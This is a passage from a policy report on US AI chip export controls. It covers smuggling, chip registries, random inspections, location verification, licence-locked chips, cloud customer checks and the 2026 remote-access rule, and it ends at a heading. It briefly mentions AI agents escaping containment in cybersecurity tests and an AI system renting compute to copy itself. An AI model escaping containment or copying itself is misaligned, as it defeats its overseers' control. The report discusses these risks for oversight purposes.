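The question of adoption applies only to the measures the papers recommended, such as a chip registry, not to their forecasts. Enforcement was weak while most of the smuggling took place. The Supermicro arrests came in March 2026, after smugglers had probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

Grunewald, Aird and Fist were right that smuggling would grow and broadly right about how it would work, but their central estimate was far too low. Huang's objection that there was no evidence of diversion has not held up. A better objection is that nobody knows the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of five, and that much of the case evidence has not yet been tested in court.

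## Proposals to register, inspect and locate exported chips

Smugglers could move so many chips partly because few people checked whether exported chips had stayed with their buyers. In 2023 and early 2024, researchers proposed several ways to check, from a list of chips and their owners to chips that stop working without a valid licence. By December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks and Nvidia had announced its own location checks for some customers, but BIS still had no general list of where exported chips should be.

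### What the researchers asked for

Muehlhauser's list had only outlined chip tracking and on-chip security features. CNAS developed the tracking proposal in its October 2023 working paper on smuggling. CNAS focused on the point of sale, where a few companies handle most of the chips, and looked for measures that would not need many more officials as exports grew.

Sellers would have new duties under this plan. For large orders, BIS would require a licence that it would normally grant, on conditions such as these:

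- the seller visits the buyer's site before or after delivery;
- staff in the United States approve the sale;
- the buyer agrees by contract to get any licence it needs before reselling the chips.

One licence could cover unlimited shipments to a buyer BIS had vetted. CNAS wanted Congress to add roughly $57 million a year to BIS's budget. About $45 million of that would go to modernising enforcement in general, and the rest would pay for a chip registry and inspections.

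### How random inspections find missing chips

The registry would work in five steps:

1. Exporters report each chip's identification number and its buyer. Owners report when they resell, destroy or lose a chip.
2. Every two weeks, BIS picks some numbers at random and asks the owners for those chips.
3. The owners mail the chips at short notice to the nearest of about 30 US commercial offices.
4. Staff read each chip's number, look for tampering and check where the package came from. They return the chip within a day or two.
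5. If a chip does not arrive or fails the inspection, BIS can visit the owner, investigate earlier owners or block further purchases.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. The deadline shows where the chip was, because it would leave little time to bring one back from China.

BIS would not need to inspect many chips. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 and secretly sent 500 of them, or 5%, to China. A randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being where it should be. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all there is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so a check of 60 finds at least one gap about 95% of the time. In general, if a share m is missing and BIS checks n chips, the chance of finding a gap is

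1 − (1 − m)^n.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips. CNAS wanted BIS to be 90% sure of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips within any six months. It estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were then abroad, so this loss would be 1% of them. The formula gives 229 checks every half-year, or about 460 a year. With 10 million chips abroad, the same loss would be 0.1%, and BIS would need ten times as many checks.

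Smuggling grew so large that fewer checks might have revealed it. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 implies that smugglers had taken about 3% of the world's AI computing power. If 3% of the chips on a registry were missing, 100 random checks would find at least one missing chip 95% of the time. Megaspeed could not account for about 37% of its GPUs in Nvidia's records. If those chips were really missing, seven random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

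These are best-case figures because they assume that the registry is complete and that nobody can fake a chip. A registry would also have trouble tracking chips sold through foreign resellers, who might not report the sales. One unaccounted-for chip proves little, since chips break and owners ignore letters, so BIS would still need investigators to follow up.

According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the dummy servers in the Supermicro case carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A mailed chip is harder to fake if the office plugs it in. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend attestation, in which a working chip proves its identity with a built-in secret cryptographic key rather than a sticker.

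CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year for 500 inspections and $12 million for 5,000, since most of the money would go on staff. It also argued that inspections would barely disrupt data centres, which already replace about 5% of their chips a year, or 100 in every 2,000, while BIS would request only one in 2,000. The 5% figure was probably too high. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced only about 0.45% a year, or nine in 2,000. Even at that rate, the inspections would add little.

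### Finding a chip by signal delay

Location verification could cover far more chips than an inspector can. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a round trip there would take 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials can therefore "rule out that the chip is further away".

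A slow response may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports mandatory checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best. Either is usually precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but neither is precise enough to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

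Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without changing the result. They don't work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse, which is when many smuggled chips change hands. A smuggler can afterwards keep the chip from responding, and officials would recognise this as suspicious only if they had a list of the chips that should respond. The checks therefore work much better with a registry, and with inspectors who can visit when a chip stops responding.

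Someone could also try to deceive the server. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private lines can make a chip seem closer than it is if the system estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. A hacker who controls a landmark server could falsify the measurements, and an attacker who extracted a chip's key could answer from another computer near the server. More landmark servers near likely smuggling routes would help with the problem of fast private lines, but preventing the use of stolen keys depends on how well the chip protects its key.

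Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A former Intel engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* thought Nvidia could write the firmware without much work.

### Chips that need permission to run

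Registries and location checks can reveal a diversion but can't undo it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed making smuggled chips useless by building a protected security module into every data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its software was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically and could refuse to do so if the chip had been smuggled.

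Besides countering smuggling, the module could help to prove how someone used a chip, for instance how much computation a training run took, without revealing the data or the model. CNAS hoped that this would make it easier to verify compliance with reporting rules and even international agreements on AI.

Many parts of the design already existed. iPhones use similar hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker who owns the chip and can take it apart. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build versions that could. It suggested starting with firmware updates that put an early form of operating licence on exported chips. The next step would be chips that show visible traces of tampering, backed by occasional inspections.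 Instead of funding the work, the government would promise chip companies easier access to export markets if they built the features.

Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility. Chip registries and software-based location checks needed engineering but no fundamental research. Hardware off-switches and meters that count a chip's operations still needed research and development. One off-switch design would put 10,000 tiny security blocks on an H100. At about 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%, so fitting them on the chip is feasible. Making them resist attack is harder, and nobody had built a working prototype.

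Ansari also cites an estimate that chips with such features would need four more years to become widespread. Even if companies had started in January 2024, the chips would not have become widespread until between mid-2029 and early 2032. Their absence in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether they would work. The delay is still a problem for the proposal, because Huawei will be making more chips without the module in the meantime.

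### More money for BIS

Congress gave BIS $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025. As late as 2025, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. The increase of $44 million was smaller than the $57 million CNAS had wanted, and came a year later. The Trump administration then asked for $450 million for 2027, more than twice the 2025 level, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap.

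They therefore favour methods that private companies can carry out, including inspections by independent auditors whom BIS would accredit. BIS has no system for accrediting them. The closest thing to a registry covers only data centres in a programme for approved foreign buyers. These data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

BIS has also imposed large penalties, though the biggest did not involve AI chips. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, and Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026 over chipmaking equipment sent to SMIC. Such penalties can deter a company with a reputation and American assets, but they have less effect on a shell company, which can close and leave nothing to collect.

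The November 2026 rule on remote access extended licensing. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries where BIS considers diversion likely. This resembles the licence CNAS had suggested for large orders, but it depends on the destination country. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

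### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and fellow Republican Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version. According to CSIS, the original bill required a security mechanism on advanced chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion. The U.S. House's July *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let companies choose among audits at the buyer's site, regular certification by an American company that controls the chips, signal-delay checks and other methods that the Commerce Secretary approved.

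The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays Foster's interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

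On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. But it was not yet law in early December, and Nvidia had helped to get a different chip bill removed from the previous year's defence bill. An August 2025 draft filed in the U.S. House (2025) gave the Commerce Secretary a year to require location checks. On a similar timetable, chips would not need them until about the end of 2027.

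### Nvidia's own software

On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to Scott's committee, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it as an option in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved almost three times that many chips in 2025.

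Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date, no list of chips and no penalty for operators that refuse. The software relies on attestation that is available only for Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips. That seems to be a limit of the software, since the Foundation for American Innovation describes a successful location test on an H100. Until Nvidia extends attestation to older chips, the H100s and H200s already abroad are outside the system. The requirement also applies to neoclouds and not to every buyer, so a shell company that claims to be in another business might avoid it.

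### Backdoors, privacy and trust

Nvidia's slogan against mandatory features was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and if the American government can use one, a hacker might find it too. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or other mechanisms that hinder a chip.

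That answers the objection to the bill, but much of the objection still applies to the 2024 proposal. CNAS argued that its design needed no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor. Yet the mechanism is meant to let whoever issues operating licences disable the chips. Ansari expects many countries to find such foreign control unacceptable. Several governments could share the power to switch chips off, but nobody has worked out that arrangement in detail.

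Privacy is easier to protect because, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data about the customer. For data centres with no internet connection, the bill's supporters propose on-site audits.

The political objection is that buyers will not trust chips that Washington can track. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a harmless mandate would suggest growing American control over the technology. Events in China partly support this. When the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, two months after the bill appeared, it cited American calls for tracking features. But Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so it might have found another reason to act against Nvidia. Distrust in other countries would cost Nvidia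 more, but buyers there have few alternatives for now, since Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

### Verdict

The United States had adopted little of this programme by early December 2026. BIS had received part of the extra money and begun to license exports to five countries at high risk of diversion. Location checks were awaiting a vote in Congress. The general registry, random return requests, accredited auditors and operating licences remain untried.

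Nvidia is responsible for enforcing location checks and has not said when its requirement starts. Nobody yet knows whether the remedies work as expected. The scale of smuggling strengthens the case for random inspections, because large losses are the easiest to detect by sampling. Foster's account and the H100 test are evidence against the claim that location checks are infeasible, but the allegations in the Supermicro case, if true, support the worry about faked inspections.

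## Identity checks on cloud customers

A Chinese developer can rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays where its exporter said it would be. Until November 2026, American export rules generally allowed this, even though sending the same chip to China required a licence. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers, whatever country they came from. The United States eventually adopted a licence requirement aimed at Chinese companies instead.

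### Why renting was legal

The export rules cover goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. BIS concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that they do not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company that had legally bought a thousand H100s could therefore rent them to a company in Beijing without seeking permission from BIS.

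CSET explained in 2023 that BIS treated cloud computing as a service and regarded the customer, not the cloud company, as the exporter. Cloud companies therefore had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used. The only existing power CSET found that BIS could use was its authority over "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States. BIS could forbid them to give Chinese customers access to controlled chips, but a foreign cloud company could keep selling to China as long as no U.S. person took part in the sale.

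BIS closed part of the gap in October 2023, when it began requiring a licence for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Alibaba could no longer legally equip its own foreign data centres with H100s, but it could still rent them from someone else. In June 2026 BIS clarified that this requirement was still in force, even though it had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, an abandoned plan to license chips worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the requirement for Chinese companies was older than the diffusion rule.

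### Whether to control it

CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) called the chip controls too easy to evade to be reliable, partly because buyers barred from purchasing the chips could legally use them through the cloud. The simplest remedy was to ban this access, and a bill introduced in July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a ban, as did CSET.

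Egan and Heim thought the cloud gave the government better control than it could have over exported chips. A cloud provider always knows how much compute a customer is using and can cut that customer off, whereas a buyer of chips can combine many small purchases into a large cluster without American officials knowing. Officials could therefore ignore small cloud users and concentrate on the few who rent enough compute to train a leading model. A ban on Chinese customers would give up this advantage, since they would move to other countries' clouds or to Chinese chips.

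In December 2023, Heim and Egan made a more specific recommendation to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They advised it to stop companies on the Entity List from renting large amounts of compute, but to leave other Chinese customers alone for now. They expected American developers to build the next generation of models first. The October 2023 executive order required those developers to report safety test results, so officials would learn about new dangers early and could quickly cut off Chinese customers. The argument depends on the government receiving the results and knowing who the customers are.

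CSET (2024) went further in its own comment to BIS the next month, advising against any control on American cloud companies' sales to Chinese customers. It thought the problem was "likely minimal" because there was little public evidence of Chinese companies training leading models on foreign clouds. China's data security law could require a government review before a company sent important data abroad, and organisations that worked for the Chinese military would avoid foreign clouds for fear of surveillance. The chips available inside China were still fairly close to the best ones abroad, which limited the benefit of renting foreign chips.

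Against this small benefit CSET set three costs:

- Foreign cloud companies would take the business. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had about two thirds of the world cloud market, but Yotta, an Indian company, had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order as many again.
- Chinese developers would turn to domestic chips, giving Chinese designers more customers and a better software ecosystem.
- American officials would lose a source of information about Chinese AI development.

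CSET agreed with Heim and Egan that better customer checks would make any control more effective, and that reports from cloud companies could help officials measure China's progress. They mainly disagreed about whether to act before the problem was large. Heim and Egan wanted to build the system early so that the government could notice growth and respond to it. CSET also expected Chinese renting to grow if the gap between Chinese and foreign chips widened, but it didn't think this justified a control in 2024.

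### How the checks would work

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on the rules that make banks identify customers and report suspicious activity. It would apply to any customer above a threshold, including American companies, since they also wanted the government to know who was developing models that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The scheme has six steps:

1. The Commerce Department sets a threshold in total operations, perhaps starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
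2. The cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into operations. Internal warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold give it time to act.
3. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the cloud company verifies its registration, directors and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it. It also asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will rent it on to others.
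4. The cloud company compares the customer with high-risk profiles that the government has defined, and reports any match.
5. It keeps records and watches for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
6. The government can order the company to pause or end the service, and BIS can require a licence for particular customers.

A customer could match a high-risk profile by being on the Entity List, having owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, or exchanging large amounts of data with one. Unclear funding or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need would also count. Egan and Heim suggested in a footnote that the checks also confirm that the customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent compute to copy itself.

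In the step 2 conversion, an H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold that Heim and Egan supported in December, would take about 70 million chip-hours, so the warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million. To finish in 60 days, a developer would need at least 48,000 H100s. Renting them would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Few customers can place an order that large, and the cloud company would have to negotiate it in advance, so it would be unlikely to overlook such a customer.

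It is harder to determine what the customer does with the chips. Cloud companies promise privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim therefore proposed inferring the use from patterns that are visible without reading the data. Training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in regular patterns, while a model in use sends a steady stream of answers to many addresses. A developer's total use also overstates the compute needed to train any one model. They estimated that experiments and revisions can bring the total to two to four times the compute of the training run.

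A customer could avoid the threshold by splitting its work among several cloud companies. Bank customers similarly split cash transactions when American banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress later made this a crime. Cloud companies could compare customer lists to detect this, although competition law might restrict them. Cryptographic methods would reveal only the customers two companies have in common. Shell companies are a harder problem, because each list may name a different firm with the same hidden owner.

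The banking precedent also shows that reporting rules need enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. In 2024 the Treasury agency that enforces these rules had a budget of $229 million, more than BIS had for all its work on export controls. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost much less, since it would cover only a handful of customers, but they still wanted penalties, spot checks and possibly rewards for whistleblowers.

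### The executive order and the unfinished rule

The United States came closest to adopting the scheme a few months after Egan and Heim published it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department until 28 January 2024 to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order initially defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would also have to identify their customers.

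The department published its draft on 29 January. It combined the reporting duty with identity checks that President Trump had ordered in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. American cloud companies would have had to verify all their foreign customers, including those who rented no AI chips. Egan and Heim had suggested a similar combination, with light checks on everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. But the draft covered only foreign customers and required AI reports only on models useful for cyberattacks. Heim and Egan had asked the department to make clear that reports should also cover models with other dangerous abilities.

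The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Trump's 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but there is no sign that the new administration tried to finish the rule.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill sponsored by the Republican congressman Mike Lawler, would let BIS require a licence for using a controlled chip over a network, just as it can for exporting one. The House passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before the end of that Congress. The House passed a new version in January 2026. The bill would not create a system for identifying customers, so BIS would still need to write rules on what cloud companies must check.

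### Chinese companies rent abroad

In early 2024, CSET described the gap between the chips legally available in China and those available elsewhere as small. It widened as China lost legal access to the H800 and later the H20, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips became available in other countries. Chinese companies responded by renting more chips abroad, as CSET had expected.

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. In November the *Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was getting access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their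 newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

These reports show that Chinese data law was a weaker barrier than CSET had thought, at least for commercial developers. They don't show how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total, and the American government didn't know either, because nobody had to report it. The loss of information that CSET feared from a control would therefore have been modest. Heim and Egan proposed that American cloud companies report twice a year how much compute they supplied to each region. That would have given the government part of the missing information, though it would have missed Malaysian and Indonesian companies.

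In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

### Customer checks in the January 2026 rule

The first binding customer checks in this area came with the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that made it easier to sell H200s to China. They applied to the buyers of the chips, who were often cloud companies themselves. The buyer's checks must keep out anyone the export rules prohibit, and the buyer must also limit the cloud services it offers on the chips. The application must list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is based there.

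This resembles the third step of Egan and Heim's scheme, but the American government has much less control over a Chinese company than over Microsoft or Amazon. BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China, and it cannot cut off a customer there. Its main sanction is to refuse the next licence. Few H200s had reached mainland China by late 2026, so the condition has had little practical effect.

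### The licence for remote access

In November 2026, when the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed was at its height, *The Information* reported that the Commerce Department was finalising a rule on remote access. The article, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

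The licence requirement applies to the chips, not the cloud service. Anyone who exports a controlled chip, or transfers it abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. Companies whose ultimate parent is based there also count. If a data centre takes on such customers later, that change of use also requires a licence, and Morrison Foerster notes that this is true even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

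This design avoids a problem that CSET had considered close to fatal. CSET thought BIS could act only through U.S. persons, so a control would drive customers to foreign cloud companies. A rule attached to the chips covers those companies too, because they need chips that the United States controls. Yotta, like Microsoft, would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer.

But the design seems to leave a gap inside the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia is not exported, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to overseas data centres in its summary of the rule, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to be outside the rule. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely reverse it. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap because it covers access to chips wherever they are.

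BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule treats renting more leniently than owning. BIS normally refuses a Chinese company that wants to buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it will consider an application from a Malaysian company that wants to buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company. This fits Egan and Heim's argument that rented chips are easier to take away.

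### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. The threshold is therefore equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

If a customer trains a model on 758 H100s for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% of their peak speed, the total is

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations in the 2023 executive order. Reaching 10^26 with that many chips would take more than ten years. Heim and Egan described a cluster of 48,000 H100s, which is about 63 times as large as the new threshold allows without a licence.

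The threshold is low enough to affect serious Chinese developers. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would total about seven times the threshold if each has the B200's TPP of 36,000. Customers below the threshold could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same work would take about five months on 758 of them.

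TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold was a total number of operations. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s for one weekend exceeds the new threshold, although it could perform only about 3 × 10^23 operations in that time. Another company could use 750 H100s for years without exceeding it. A speed limit has the advantage that an exporter can apply it before shipping the chips, when nobody yet knows how long a customer will use them. A limit on total operations requires the cloud company to keep counting each customer's operations.

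The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a single system. If linked sites were counted separately, a customer could avoid the limit by renting 700 chips at each of three sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm expects the threshold and how operators must add up their sites to be important issues in the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

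### Recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which depend on recommendations for their main businesses and also develop leading language models.

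A company could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model, since the same chips can do both. The cloud company would have to notice this without looking at the customer's data. Heim and Egan's outside signals can help separate training from everyday use, but it would be harder to tell language-model training from recommender training, which may also run on large clusters with a lot of communication between chips. The exemption therefore brings back the problem of verifying a customer's purpose, which a rule based only on the amount of compute would mostly avoid.

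### Existing services and enforcement

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips would be a serious penalty for a company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but it would matter less to one that has all the chips it needs and only wants to rent them out until they wear out.

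The legal status of older arrangements is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "contestable" claims in the rule about whether earlier deployments serving Chinese companies had been legal. Operators who relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions may now have to consider whether they could be penalized for past business.

For new sales, the requirement depends on what the exporter knows. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by refusing to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership among their customers. But the chain can be long, and each seller may honestly know only about the next buyer. For example, Nvidia may sell chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a data centre, which rents them to a reseller,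 whose customer is a Singapore company with a hidden Chinese owner.

BIS has few ways to check such a chain because it has little staff in the region and no register of large cloud customers. A customer that spreads its work among unlinked data centres would look like several small customers. Egan and Heim expected this evasion and proposed that cloud companies share information to counter it, but published summaries of the rule do not include that remedy.

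The US government has threatened to punish countries as well as companies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia and Indonesia have their own officials and records, so their help could make up for much of what BIS lacks. But both earn money from data centres that serve Chinese customers, which gives them a reason not to look closely for evasion.

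BIS has to enforce the rule, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. This is unusual, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen it happen before. The Treasury has long experience with customer checks in banking, so its involvement might help with ownership questions. Much will depend on how BIS interprets the details when it receives the first applications.

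### Licensing Chinese customers and overseeing AI development

The November 2026 rule and the 2023 scheme both make data centres look into their large customers, but for different purposes. The table compares them with the draft rule of January 2024.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | January 2024 draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any large customer, including Americans | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Companies from China, Macau and other D:5 countries |
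| What triggers the main duty | Total operations, at first about as many as GPT-4 took | Any foreign account, with reports on certain large models | More than 12,000,000 TPP at one data centre or several linked ones |
| Main duty | Verify the customer, keep records, report high-risk cases | Verify the customer, report certain training runs | Get a licence for the chips |
| What the government learns | Who is renting enough compute to train a leading model | Who the foreign customers are and which large models they train | Which data centres apply to serve Chinese companies |

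Under the 2026 rule, a company from the United States, France or India could rent 50,000 H100s and train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and its cloud provider would not have to report it. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered all such companies. It would also have given officials a regular list of the largest developers, which they could use to check compliance with other safety duties.

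The 2026 rule is in one respect stricter than Egan and Heim wanted. They would have let most Chinese companies keep renting after an identity check, and restricted only those on the Entity List. Now every Chinese company above a fairly low limit needs a licence, unless it is covered by the exemption for recommender systems. Egan and Heim's case for leniency relied on customer checks and safety reports to warn officials in time. That case was much weaker by November 2026, because Biden's reporting order was gone and the customer checks had never started.

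The argument for a general scheme did not depend on China. CNAS notes that in summer 2026 four leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents did not involve an AI system renting its own computing power, but they make that possibility, which Egan and Heim raised in a footnote, seem less far-fetched than it did in 2023. A licence based on where a company has its headquarters does not address this danger.

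### Verdict

The United States did not adopt general identity checks on large cloud customers. The Commerce Department drafted a partial version in January 2024 but did not finish it before Trump revoked the order that its AI provisions were based on. The remote-access licence requirement of November 2026 is binding, but it covers Chinese customers and not frontier training in general. It is too early to judge enforcement, since existing services have until February 2027 to apply for a licence.

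Egan and Heim's scheme is therefore untested. They were right that the gap needed watching, and the best argument for the reports they proposed is that the government did not know how much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad. CSET may well have been right that the problem was small in January 2024, and it correctly named the condition under which it would grow. CSET also warned that foreign cloud companies would take over the business, but that warning applied to a control on American companies, and BIS found a way to cover both American and foreign ones. It is not yet known whether the new licence will push more Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, and its effect will be hard to separate from Beijing's own pressure on them to switch.

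## Worldwide licensing of chips and its reversal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the diffusion rule, the broadest control on computing power the United States had ever published. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders, and would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Eighteen months later, the November 2026 rule on remote access repealed the diffusion rule and replaced it with controls that cover far fewer countries.

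### What the rule shared with the 2023 ideas

Two of Muehlhauser's ideas, licences for large clusters of chips and export controls on frontier models, came closest to becoming law through the diffusion rule. He suggested the compute that $1 billion could buy as a possible cut-off for models. At $5 per chip-hour, that is 200 million H100-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed, about three times the cut-off of 10^26 that BIS chose.

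Some of the reasoning was similar too. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (FR Tracker, 2025) warns in its preamble that AI models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It also mentions cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance.

But Muehlhauser also wanted to license large clusters inside the United States, so that the government would know where dangerous amounts of compute were. Under the diffusion rule, an American company could build a cluster of any size in Texas without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the world's AI should run on "American rails" and that frontier training should stay in the United States. Both aims concern which countries lead in AI, and the rule did not require anyone to test a model for safety.

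### Three groups of countries

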